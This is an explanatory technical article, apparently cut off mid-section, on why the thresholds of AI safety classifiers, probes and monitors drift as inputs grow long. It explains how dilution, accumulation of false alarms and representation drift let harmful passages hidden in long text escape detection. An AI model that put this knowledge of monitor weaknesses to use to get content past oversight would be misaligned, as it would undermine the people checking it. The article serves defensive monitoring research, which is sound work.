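# How safety classifier calibration shifts as input length grows

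## What a safety score means, and the short texts on which it is validated

A safety classifier scores a text for harm. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use classifiers to screen what users send and what the models send back. If a text's score passes a fixed threshold, the company blocks the text, holds it for review or stops the agent. Developers mostly choose the threshold using short texts, such as single questions or single answers. In use, the classifier may also have to score whole documents, long conversations and the records of agents that have worked for hours.

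The threshold often fails on long inputs. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in harmless text and found that the share of harmful inputs caught by 15 classifiers fell by about 50 percentage points on average as the inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 words. There are two possible explanations. Length may lower all the scores together, which a lower threshold would fix, or it may erase the difference between the scores of harmful and harmless inputs, which no threshold can fix. Telling the two apart requires understanding what a score means and which texts it has been validated on.

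### Tokens and kinds of classifier

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token is about three quarters of a word on average, so 1,000 words make roughly 1,300 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in, and anything longer has to be cut or split first. Some papers give lengths in words and others in tokens, so the same number can mean different lengths. For example, "32k" means words in *LongGuard* but tokens in *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on a guard model.

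A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. OpenAI runs one called Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. Safety Reasoner is too slow and costly to run on everything on a platform. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), smaller and faster classifiers first select the content it assesses, and it sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait.

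A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the activations of the model being watched, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. The model computes them anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. A probe also depends on the one model it reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what happens when a developer updates the watched model but leaves the probe and its threshold unchanged.

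A monitor is a general language model prompted to judge the transcript of another model or agent. It needs no special training. OpenAI uses language-model graders this way in its safety tests to check whether a model's replies in many-turn conversations break policy. Reward models score how good an answer is and are used in training and ranking. They are not safety classifiers, but they also turn a text of any length into one number.

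### From a prompt to a decision

Take the question "how to kill a mosquito". Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, give it as an example of a harmless prompt with an alarming word in it. A typical guard model receives the question inside a template that lists the forbidden categories and asks for a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". The guard then computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Only two of these logits matter. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual way of turning them into a probability:

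p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Suppose the logit for "unsafe" is 2.0 and the logit for "safe" is 1.0. The score is then 0.73, so the guard flags the mosquito question at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The score depends only on the margin between the two logits, and these thresholds correspond to margins of 0 and about 2.2. Anything that adds a constant to the margin, even if it is unrelated to harm, therefore moves a text towards the threshold or away from it.

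Guards give different scores even to a blank prompt. Liu and colleagues tested several guards on a prompt containing only a single space. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, rated it safe with a probability of 99.5%. Aegis-Guard-Defensive, from NVIDIA, gave it a 29.4% probability of being safe, so it would flag the prompt at a threshold of 0.5. A guard's score therefore combines evidence from the text with a bias that is present even without any text.

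The score need not come from a verdict token. Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard masks parts of the text and measures how well a model can fill the gaps, once assuming the text is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. Its score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. A probe usually computes something simpler, such as a weighted sum of activations. In each case, the classifier compares its score with a single threshold to decide whether the text is unsafe.

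Some guards, though, produce scores that leave little room to adjust the threshold. A reasoning guard writes a chain of thought before its verdict, and by then the verdict is almost certain. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) measured the verdict probabilities of one such guard and found 99.8% of them at zero or one. An operator who wanted to flag no more than 1% of harmless inputs would have kept only about a tenth of the guard's recall. Several commercial services return only a label, with no score, as *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) noted in a comparison of 19 guards.

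### Ranking and calibration

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it doesn't flag. All three change with the threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate harmful texts from harmless ones, regardless of the threshold the operator has picked. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

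Expected calibration error, or ECE, asks whether the probabilities are true. If a guard is 90% confident in each of a hundred verdicts, about ninety of them should be right. To compute ECE one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts there, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

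Here N is the number of texts, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of verdicts in the bin that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is the mean confidence of those verdicts. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to its verdict, so a text with an unsafe score of 0.1 counts as a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.9.

In a ten-text example, a classifier scores five harmful texts 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless ones 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags four of the harmful texts and one of the harmless ones, so recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 20%. At 0.75, recall drops to 60% and the false-positive rate to zero. The harmful text has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless text, so AUROC is 0.88. For ECE, the ten verdicts fall into five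 bins of two, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Both verdicts at 0.70 are wrong and all the others are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are therefore 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.40, which average to an ECE of 29%.

On a test set that is half harmful, a classifier that scores every harmful text 0.95 and every harmless text 0.75 ranks the texts perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. But at a threshold of 0.5 it flags everything, and its ECE is 40%, because half its verdicts are wrong and carry a confidence of 0.75. A threshold of 0.85 would have produced no mistakes. A classifier that scores every text 0.5 has the opposite problem. It is perfectly calibrated on this set, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it cannot tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

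Published results come close to the first of these toy cases. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards by F1 at the standard threshold of 0.5 and by AUPRC. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures ranking, as AUROC does. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts with safe and unsafe answers, Google's ShieldGemma 2B ranked texts well, with an AUPRC of 90.9 out of 100, but its F1 was only 26.2. If the sample is split about evenly between safe and unsafe, flagging every text would give an F1 of about 67.

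Qwen3Guard 8B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a less extreme case. It had the best average AUPRC, 94.1, but an average ECE of 13.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, it ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard did (89.8 against 84.5) but had a lower F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (68.9 against 77.6).

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct miscalibration, divides both logits by one constant fitted on held-out examples. In Na's tests, it cut the ECE of a guard that gives a label without reasoning from 4.3% to 1.5%. Scaling makes the probabilities more or less extreme but keeps the texts in the same order, so it cannot change AUROC. With a two-way verdict, it also cannot move any text across 0.5. A low ECE after temperature scaling is therefore not evidence that the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmful texts from harmless ones.

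In this literature, "calibration" can also mean setting a threshold to meet a target error rate, for instance at the score that only 1% of known harmless texts exceed. This works even if the scores are not accurate probabilities, as long as the sample of harmless texts resembles the harmless texts the classifier will later score.

### A threshold belongs to a population

Suppose the margins of harmless texts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful texts follow the same curve centered at 4. A developer sets the threshold at 2.33, so that 1% of harmless texts exceed it. At this threshold, recall is 95%. The classifier is then used on a different population of texts.

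| Population | Mean margin, harmless | Mean margin, harmful | AUROC | False-positive rate, old threshold | Recall, old threshold | Recall after resetting to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's sample | 0 | 4 | 0.998 | 1% | 95% | 95% |
| All margins 2 lower | −2 | 2 | 0.998 | almost 0% | 37% | 95% |
| Only harmful margins lower, by 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 1% | 9% | 9% |

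When all the margins drop by 2, recall at the old threshold falls to 37%, but the ranking doesn't change, and a new threshold of 0.33 restores 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. When only the harmful texts' margins drop, the false-positive rate stays at 1% but recall falls to 9%. The developer can recover some recall by accepting more false positives, but cannot return to 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. An operator who monitors only the false-positive rate would miss this second, worse problem, and one who monitors only recall couldn't tell which of the two had occurred. Telling them apart requires scores for both harmful and harmless texts from the new population. Real curves are also less tidy than the ones in this example.

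Several papers from late 2026 raise the concern that a threshold chosen on one set of data may not work on another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), uses *calibration transfer* to mean a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate when the harmless traffic changes. Curated instruction sets can differ substantially from what real users type, so a detector that looks well calibrated on the curated sets may have a very different false-positive rate on real traffic.

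*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* counts a probe as damaged if an update to the model it monitors at least doubles the probe's false positives or cuts them by at least half. The drop counts as damage because a probe that flags less may be missing harmful content.

The format of the input can also shift calibration. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard defers to a human or a stronger model whenever its confidence is below a threshold tuned on development data. Without special calibration training, the guard's confidence was unstable on text in other formats, such as an agent's record or a text judged against a supplied policy, and it would have deferred most cases. It was accurate on the few cases it did decide, so measuring accuracy only on those cases would have made the guard look excellent.

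The texts in deployment can also differ greatly in length from those in the developer's sample.

### How long the test texts are

Most guard models are evaluated on the same few public datasets. Chen and colleagues needed short labelled texts to hide in long ones, so they counted the words in these datasets.

| Set | Texts judged | Number | Mean length in words | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
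| ToxicChat | prompts | 5,083 | 28 | 7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | prompts | 1,680 | 111 | 31% |
| WildGuardTest | prompts | 1,699 | 75 | 44% |
| WildGuardTest | responses | 1,709 | 272, after a prompt of 75 | 17% |
| Aegis 2.0 | prompts | 1,964 | 45 | 54% |
| Aegis 2.0 | responses | 813 | 116, after a prompt of 13 | 48% |
| HarmBench | prompts | 320 | 65 | 100% |
| HarmBench | responses | 602 | 218, after a prompt of 160 | 45% |
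| Qwen3GuardTest | responses | 1,059 | 681, after a prompt of 13 | 54% |

Even the longest of these, Qwen3GuardTest, averages under 700 words including the prompt. XSTest, a popular set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and contrasting harmful prompts, averages 8 words. An input of 32,000 words is more than a thousand times as long as the average ToxicChat prompt.

These figures are means. A few items are much longer, and evaluations do not always use them in full. Liu and colleagues truncated some extremely long texts in the OpenAI Moderation set at a length of 1,800 to avoid running out of memory, and they capped responses at 500. They give no unit, but tokens seem likely.

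Test sets with the same name can also contain different texts. HarmBench began as a collection of harmful requests for testing whether models would comply, and researchers have used different subsets of it. *WildGuard* (2024) uses 239 prompts, compared with the 320 in the table. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses 400 direct requests with a mean of 18 tokens and a maximum of 39. A score "on HarmBench" may therefore refer to requests averaging 18 tokens or to 218-word responses to 160-word prompts.

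The last column of the table matters for reading F1. Suppose a guard has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. On WildGuardTest prompts, 44% of which are harmful, about 93% of its flags would be correct. On ToxicChat, where 7% are harmful, the figure would be about 58%. If one text in a thousand were harmful, it would be under 2%. F1 and precision depend on the share of harmful texts as much as on the classifier, so false-positive rate and recall are safer to carry from one setting to another. They still depend on which harmless and which harmful texts the set contains.

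### What recent reports test

The choice of test sets has changed little since 2023. *Llama Guard* (2023), the report on Meta's first guard model, used two public benchmarks, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. In October 2025, OpenAI published results on the same two external sets for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight guards that read a policy supplied by the operator. The larger model reached an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI Moderation and 79.3% on ToxicChat, while Safety Reasoner reached 82.8% and 81.3%.

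OpenAI also ran a harder internal test in which a guard receives several policies at once, and a text counts as correct only if the guard labels it correctly under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's in-house guard, 52.2%. The gap between the open guards and the in-house one is barely visible on the public sets but is about six to nine points on this test, which is closer to the company's own work. The report gives no ECE and no results by length. According to the report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

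*ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised domains, includes OpenAI Moderation, XSTest, HarmBench, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest among its public benchmarks. Lek and colleagues used OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and XSTest for prompts and added several sets of short responses. Kang and colleagues used more varied data than most, with more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, some of them conversations. They reported F1, recall and false-positive rate, but left out measures that need a score, partly because some services do not provide one and partly because they saw "no clear evidence" that the probabilities from the others were calibrated.

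*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compares current guards and follows the same pattern. Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA, which makes some of the guards, but says it did the analysis independently. Each guard classified 7,232 single prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. Based on the mean lengths Chen and colleagues give for these sets, the prompts average about 38 words. The test did not cover responses. Artificial Analysis reduced every output to safe or unsafe and published F1, recall and specificity (the share of harmless texts let through), weighting each set equally in the averages.

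The company timed the guards on 450 prompts that varied in label and length, but it did not break down accuracy by length. It says future benchmarks should cover multi-turn conversations and tool calls.

*AprielGuard* is an exception. Its evaluation includes a set of long inputs, built for the purpose, of up to 32,000 tokens. These include retrieved documents, many-turn conversations, incident summaries and operational reports, some with malicious content inserted. *AprielGuard* reports precision, recall, F1 and false-positive rate for the benchmark as a whole. Combining all lengths can hide the difference between a good result at 2,000 tokens and a bad one at 30,000. Reporting each range of lengths separately would show it.

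### Measurements of guard calibration

In 2024, Liu and colleagues published the first broad study of whether guard scores are calibrated. They measured the ECE of nine guards on public sets of prompts and responses. On prompts, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Most of the guards they plotted were overconfident, giving most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence.

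Calibration error varies widely across the datasets behind these averages. Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI Moderation and 68.1% on HarmBench prompts. WildGuard is another example of a model that classified well but was poorly calibrated, with an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on prompts under jailbreak attacks.

To correct the miscalibration, they fitted a temperature on XSTest, whose prompts are very short, and applied it to other datasets. For Llama Guard on the WildGuardMix test prompts, this lowered ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a temperature fitted on only 100 WildGuardMix examples lowered it to 19.9%. For Llama Guard 3 on responses, the XSTest temperature raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while one fitted on the matching sample lowered it to 8.6%. XSTest differs from WildGuardMix in more than length, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length. It does show that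 a correction fitted on one kind of short text may fail on another that is only moderately different.

In a small appendix, Liu and colleagues examined whether guards did badly on jailbreak prompts because the prompts were jailbreaks or only because they were long. They split the prompts into three length ranges and computed ECE for each.

| Guard | ECE, length under 200 | ECE, length 200 to 500 | ECE, length 500 and over |
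|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.4% | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.9% | 61.9% | 50.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.4% |

They judged the figures similar across ranges and concluded that the jailbreaks, not the length, caused the poor calibration. The figures are less similar for Llama Guard 3, whose error is 16 points lower on the longest prompts than on the shortest. If length had an effect here, it improved calibration. But different attacks produce prompts of different lengths, so the ranges also differ in the kind of attack. Because all the prompts come from attacks, the table doesn't measure false alarms on long harmless texts. A range that starts at 500 also provides little evidence about inputs of 10,000 words. The result is fair evidence against length as the explanation for bad scores on jailbreaks, but it provides little evidence about documents or agent sessions.

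Later figures look better, though some caution is warranted. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to score paraphrases consistently cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35 to 40%. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 23 to 25% after this training on BeaverTails, a set of prompts with responses. Lek and colleagues found average ECEs ranging from 8.8% for their own LLaDA-Guard to 25.8% for Granite Guardian 2B. Llama Guard 3 averaged 9.5% and WildGuard 10.9%.

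These last two numbers are not evidence of progress since 2024, because the models are the same. Liu's group and Lek's group also used some of the same test sets, and their figures disagree even on those.

| ECE on the same set | Llama Guard 3, Liu | Llama Guard 3, Lek | WildGuard, Liu | WildGuard, Lek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% | 19.8% | 8.0% |
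| XSTest | 13.9% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| BeaverTails | 32.3% | 26.6% | 23.2% | 12.7% |

Lek's figures are lower in every row, sometimes by more than half. Liu's group drew a random 2,000 items from BeaverTails and cut long inputs, while Lek's group used most sets as released. Differences in templates or binning may also contribute to the gap. An ECE from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for an ECE from another. Testing whether calibration changes with length requires measuring short and long texts with the same code and template.

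Lek and colleagues report ECE separately for each dataset. They also tested prompts padded with increasing amounts of filler, but measured F1, not calibration.

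## Three ways in which length changes a score

Adding filler to a harmful prompt doesn't change the harm in it. If the score changes, one likely cause is pooling, the rule that combines the scores of many tokens or passages into one. If pooling takes an average, a harmful passage counts for less as the harmless text around it grows (dilution). If it takes the maximum, a longer harmless text has more chances to trigger a false alarm (accumulation). Length can also change the activations themselves before pooling (representation drift).

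### Dilution under an average

Suppose a classifier scores every token, takes the mean and flags the text if the mean is above 0. A harmful passage of 200 tokens scores +6 per token, and the harmless tokens around it score −3. For a text of N tokens the score is

mean = (200 × 6 − 3 × (N − 200)) / N = −3 + 1,800 / N

At 400 tokens the mean is +1.5 and the classifier flags the text. At 600 tokens it is exactly 0. At 900,000 tokens it is −2.998, almost the same as for a harmless text. The classifier catches the harmful passage only when that passage makes up more than a third of the text.

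If every harmless text scored exactly −3, a threshold of −2.999 would still catch the passage at 900,000 tokens, but harmless texts vary. If token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 3, the mean of N tokens has a standard deviation of 3/√N. This noise shrinks more slowly than the passage's contribution of 1,800/N and eventually exceeds it. Whole texts also differ. A security manual, for example, contains more alarming words than a cookbook. The last column of the table adds such differences, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between texts.

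| Length in tokens | Mean score with the harmful passage | AUROC, token noise only | AUROC, texts also differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | −2.82 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 100,000 | −2.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 900,000 | −2.998 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If token noise is the only source of variation, the old threshold of 0 misses nearly every harmful text of 10,000 tokens, but a threshold of −2.93 would catch nearly all of them at a 1% false-positive rate. If the texts also differ from one another, no threshold works well at that length, because averaging over more tokens removes the token noise but not the differences between texts. A security manual's subject matter, for example, still affects its score however long the manual is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests at deployment scale, a probe that averages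 over tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts.

### Dilution under attention

Guard models and monitors weight tokens unequally. They are mostly transformers, in which components called attention heads gather information from the tokens of the input. A head gives each token a logit for relevance (separate from the verdict logits described earlier), and the softmax function turns these logits into weights that add up to 1. If one token's logit exceeds those of m other tokens by Δ, its weight is

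α = 1 / (1 + m × e^(−Δ))

With an advantage of 8, the token gets about 75% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% among a million, where it would need an advantage of about 14.9 to keep 75%. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that the formula gives an upper limit on the relevant token's weight whenever at least m tokens score within Δ of it. They also proved that guaranteeing a fixed weight requires an advantage that grows with the logarithm of the length. Each tenfold increase in length raises the required advantage by about 2.3.

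An advantage of 8 is realistic but slightly high. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest logit in every head. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one, with maxima of 14.8 and 32.7. With a gap of 5.7, a token can get at most about 7% of the weight among 4,000 tokens, or 0.03% among a million. They also proved that the logits in a transformer with a finite vocabulary stay within fixed bounds, so every token's weight eventually falls towards zero as the input grows.

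In practice, a harmful passage has many tokens, so attention resists dilution much better than a plain average does. Among a million tokens, 200 with a logit advantage of 8 each would together keep 37% of the weight. In six guard models that Chen and colleagues examined, attention to the harmful passage fell only three- to fivefold while the input grew 128-fold. But a few distracting tokens can dilute attention more than many irrelevant ones. If ten of the 1,000 tokens have logits only 1 below the relevant token's, its weight drops from 75% to 20%. Harmless text about weapons or hacking may contain many such distracting tokens.

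Reasoning before the verdict doesn't necessarily help. Bansal's group asked Qwen3 models to find a bug in a code repository or a faulty entry in a bank's transaction log. Accuracy fell sharply as the surrounding material grew longer. Extra reasoning improved results on short inputs but made little difference on long ones. Their explanation is that a reasoning token's attention weight on the relevant text limits how much of that text's signal the token can carry. A guard that overlooks a passage while reading may then reason only about the rest of the input.

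Some models counteract dilution by scaling the logits with length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a method that multiplies them by a constant times the logarithm of the number of tokens. If the multiplier is 1 at 1,000 tokens, it is 2 at a million, which turns a logit advantage of 8 into 16 and gives the token about 90% of the weight. The method sharpens attention to whichever token has the highest logit, harmful or not. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single multiplier cannot suit every head because heads need different amounts of scaling.

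A small attention weight does not always mean lost information. If the harmless tokens add almost nothing in the direction that signals harm, dilution only shrinks the signal, and a later layer normalization step, which rescales vectors to a standard size, can enlarge it again. According to *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), dilution then does not harm the final prediction as long as the number of tokens competing for attention has a fixed limit. Neutral filler may meet that condition, but long text in which many tokens nearly tie for attention does not.

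### Accumulation under a maximum

A classifier can avoid dilution by splitting the text into windows, scoring each one separately and flagging the text if any window crosses the threshold. Harmless windows then cannot pull down the score of a harmful one, but each of them can raise a false alarm. If a harmless window does so with probability p, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n windows is

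P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

A million tokens fill 1,953 windows of 512 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window, a harmless text of that length produces about two false alarms on average, and the classifier flags it 86% of the time. For the classifier to flag only 1% of such texts, the rate per window has to be about 5 in a million.

Lowering the rate requires a higher threshold, which reduces recall. The last two columns of the table are based on the bell curves from the earlier example, with harmless margins centered at 0 and harmful ones at 4. In these columns, only one window is harmful, and only the flags it triggers are counted.

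| Length in tokens | Windows | Harmless texts flagged at 0.1% per window | Rate per window for 1% overall | Threshold needed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 2.33 | 95% |
| 8,192 | 16 | 1.6% | 0.063% | 3.23 | 78% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 6.2% | 0.016% | 3.60 | 65% |
| 128,000 | 250 | 22% | 0.004% | 3.94 | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,953 | 86% | 0.0005% | 4.41 | 34% |

The harmful window looks the same in every row, but the classifier must distinguish it from more harmless windows as the input grows. At a million tokens, the threshold that keeps false alarms at 1% catches only a third of the harmful texts.

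The threshold climbs slowly because the maximum of n noise terms does. Let M be the largest of n scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any positive s,

e^(s × E[M]) ≤ E[e^(sM)] ≤ n × e^(s²/2)

The inequality on the left holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The one on the right holds because e^(sM) is one of n positive terms and so cannot exceed their sum, and each term has a mean of e^(s²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/s + s/2, and this bound is lowest at s = √(2 ln n), so

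E[M] ≤ √(2 ln n)

The bound does not require the scores to be independent, as Nobel (2023) points out in *Gaussian Extreme Values*. For independent scores, it grows at the right rate but is too high as an estimate. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculated that the highest of 500 scores has a true mean of 3.04, where the bound gives 3.53, and that the highest of a million has a true mean of 4.86, where the bound gives 5.26. They recommend instead the level that a single score exceeds with probability 0.56/n. For 1,953 windows, this is 3.44 rather than 3.89.

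The difference matters when the formula is used as a threshold. DasGupta and his coauthors simulated 10,000 scores, 60 of which contained a weak signal. A threshold of √(2 ln n) detected about 6 of the 60 on average. Somewhat lower thresholds detected up to 14 but controlled false alarms less strictly. A threshold set at the average maximum, however, would flag about 43% of harmless texts if the windows were independent.

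Windows from one text are not independent. They share a topic, style and vocabulary, so false alarms tend to cluster, which usually reduces the effect of accumulation. If windows behaved identically in runs of ten, a million tokens would contain only about 195 independent chances of a false alarm, and the classifier would flag 18% of harmless texts instead of 86%. If all windows of a text behaved identically, it would flag 0.1%. False alarms can also concentrate in certain texts. If one text in ten is security code whose windows raise false alarms 1% of the time, and the others never raise any, the average rate per window is still 0.1%, but the classifier flags 10% of long texts. People who write security code would see nearly all of their long sessions flagged.

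Correlation makes the true rate hard to predict from windows alone, but an operator can still set a safe limit. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the chances for each window, even when the windows are correlated. Dividing the 1% by 1,953 gives 5.1 in a million, almost the same as the figure for independent windows. With correlated windows, this threshold is stricter than it needs to be, which lowers recall. Probes that take maxima over tokens face a similar problem, and one that Kramár's group tested flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

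### Representation drift

Dilution and accumulation would occur even if each token's score stayed the same at every length. In practice, the values behind the scores can change too. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each token it attends to, and an average of many items varies less than an average of few. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) proves that the variance of one component of a head's output, measured across different inputs of the same length, tends to zero as that length grows. The proof assumes that the tokens are independent draws from a finite vocabulary and that the vectors being averaged have a mean of zero.

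With equal weights, the variance of an average of N independent items is the variance of one item divided by N. The standard deviation therefore falls as 1/√N, so an input a hundred times as long has a tenth of the spread. Softmax weights are unequal, but once they disperse, no token can dominate the average and the spread still shrinks.

Real language breaks the assumptions because each word depends on the words before it, so Li and his coauthors measured the effect in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, using 100 sequences at each length. The standard deviation fell roughly as 1/√N, as the theory predicts, when the tokens were random and carried no information about their positions. It also fell clearly when position information was included and when the input was ordinary consecutive sentences.

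A classifier fitted to short inputs is calibrated to the scores that harmless and harmful texts get at short lengths. Suppose a probe's scores follow the same bell curves as before, with the threshold at 2.33. If length shrinks these scores tenfold, harmful texts score about 0.4 and the probe flags nothing. A threshold of 0.233 would restore the original recall. If the scores also shift upwards by 3, the old threshold flags everything. Neither change affects how the texts are ranked. The ranking gets worse if the score also contains noise that does not shrink with length, for example from other parts of the model. Such noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would barely matter on short texts, but it would reduce AUROC to 0.81 on long ones.

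Li and colleagues tried to undo the drift in a one-layer transformer trained to find the largest of up to 16 items. On longer lists, the outputs of its attention head bunched together and their overall mean moved, so the next layer received values unlike those it had trained on. Accuracy fell from 99.6% at 16 items to 78.0% at 1,024 and 20.8% at 16,384. Adding layer normalization directly after the attention head stabilized the overall mean and variance, and raised accuracy consistently but only slightly, to 81.0% at 1,024 items and 22.6% at 16,384. If a change of scale had been the main problem, normalization should have recovered far more, so most of the loss probably came from dispersed attention. The test is imperfect because individual components still lost variance after normalization, and because large models have many layers and heads.

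Drift also occurs in models without attention. Recurrent models such as Mamba-2 read a text in order and update a summary of it, called the state, at each token. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) found that the size of this state keeps growing in a small Mamba-2 model. The model fails on texts beyond its training length because the state takes on values that did not occur in training. Size alone does not explain the failures, since a training method that fixed them produced even larger states.

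Some changes over a long conversation come from its content rather than its length. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in a model's activations that separated true answers from false ones. After a few turns of role-play about whether the model was conscious, true and false answers to questions on that subject had switched sides along the direction, while answers to general science questions kept roughly their original order. Length alone would have changed both. A probe may therefore fail late in a conversation because of what was said, so a test of length has to hold the content fixed.

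### Shifted scores and lost separation

A new threshold corrects for any shift in scores that doesn't change how inputs are ranked. This is easy to do for length, because the operator always knows how long an input is and can use a different threshold for each range of lengths.

A single AUROC for all lengths can hide this kind of shift. Suppose the bell curves centered at 0 and 4 are for short texts, and long texts score 8 points lower, at −8 and −4. Within each length, AUROC is 0.998. In a test set with equal numbers of short and long texts, nearly every long harmful text scores below nearly every short harmless one, and AUROC drops to 0.75. The classifier appears much worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones, although using a separate threshold for each length would fix this. Separation therefore has to be measured among texts of similar length.

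Like ShieldGemma, a probe can rank texts well and still have a badly placed threshold. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that detect instructions an attacker has planted in material an agent reads. It compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the planted text. The probes ranked the attack higher with a median AUROC of 0.87, yet at the default threshold of 0.5 they flagged a median of 80% of the harmless moments. The probes had largely learned at what point in a conversation attacks tend to arrive, so length was not the main cause of the false alarms. A higher threshold would have removed many of them but lowered recall. New training data worked better, raising AUROC to 0.98 and cutting the false alarms to 17%.

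Changing the threshold cannot fix a low AUROC at one length, but the activations may still differ between harmful and harmless texts. The classifier may be applying rules that only suit short texts. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a classifier that compares each input's activations with those of labelled examples, and found that its AUROC on long prompts rose from 0.55 to 0.72 when the examples were also long. This required no change to the model.

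## Guard models that read the whole text

A guard model that reads a whole document gives one verdict on all of it, so a harmful passage has to affect that verdict even when thousands of harmless words surround it. Chen and colleagues measured how often such passages do so in their hidden-passage benchmark, using 15 guard configurations and eight input lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words.

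### How the benchmark hides a passage

The passages come from 17 public safety benchmarks, including ToxicChat, WildGuardTest and HarmBench. For each length, the team drew up to 50 harmful and 50 harmless passages from each benchmark, sampling prompts and responses separately. The filler comes from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles, cut into blocks of at most 2,048 characters, or about 340 words. The team ran several guard models on every block, once as a prompt and once as a response, and discarded any block that at least one model classified as unsafe.

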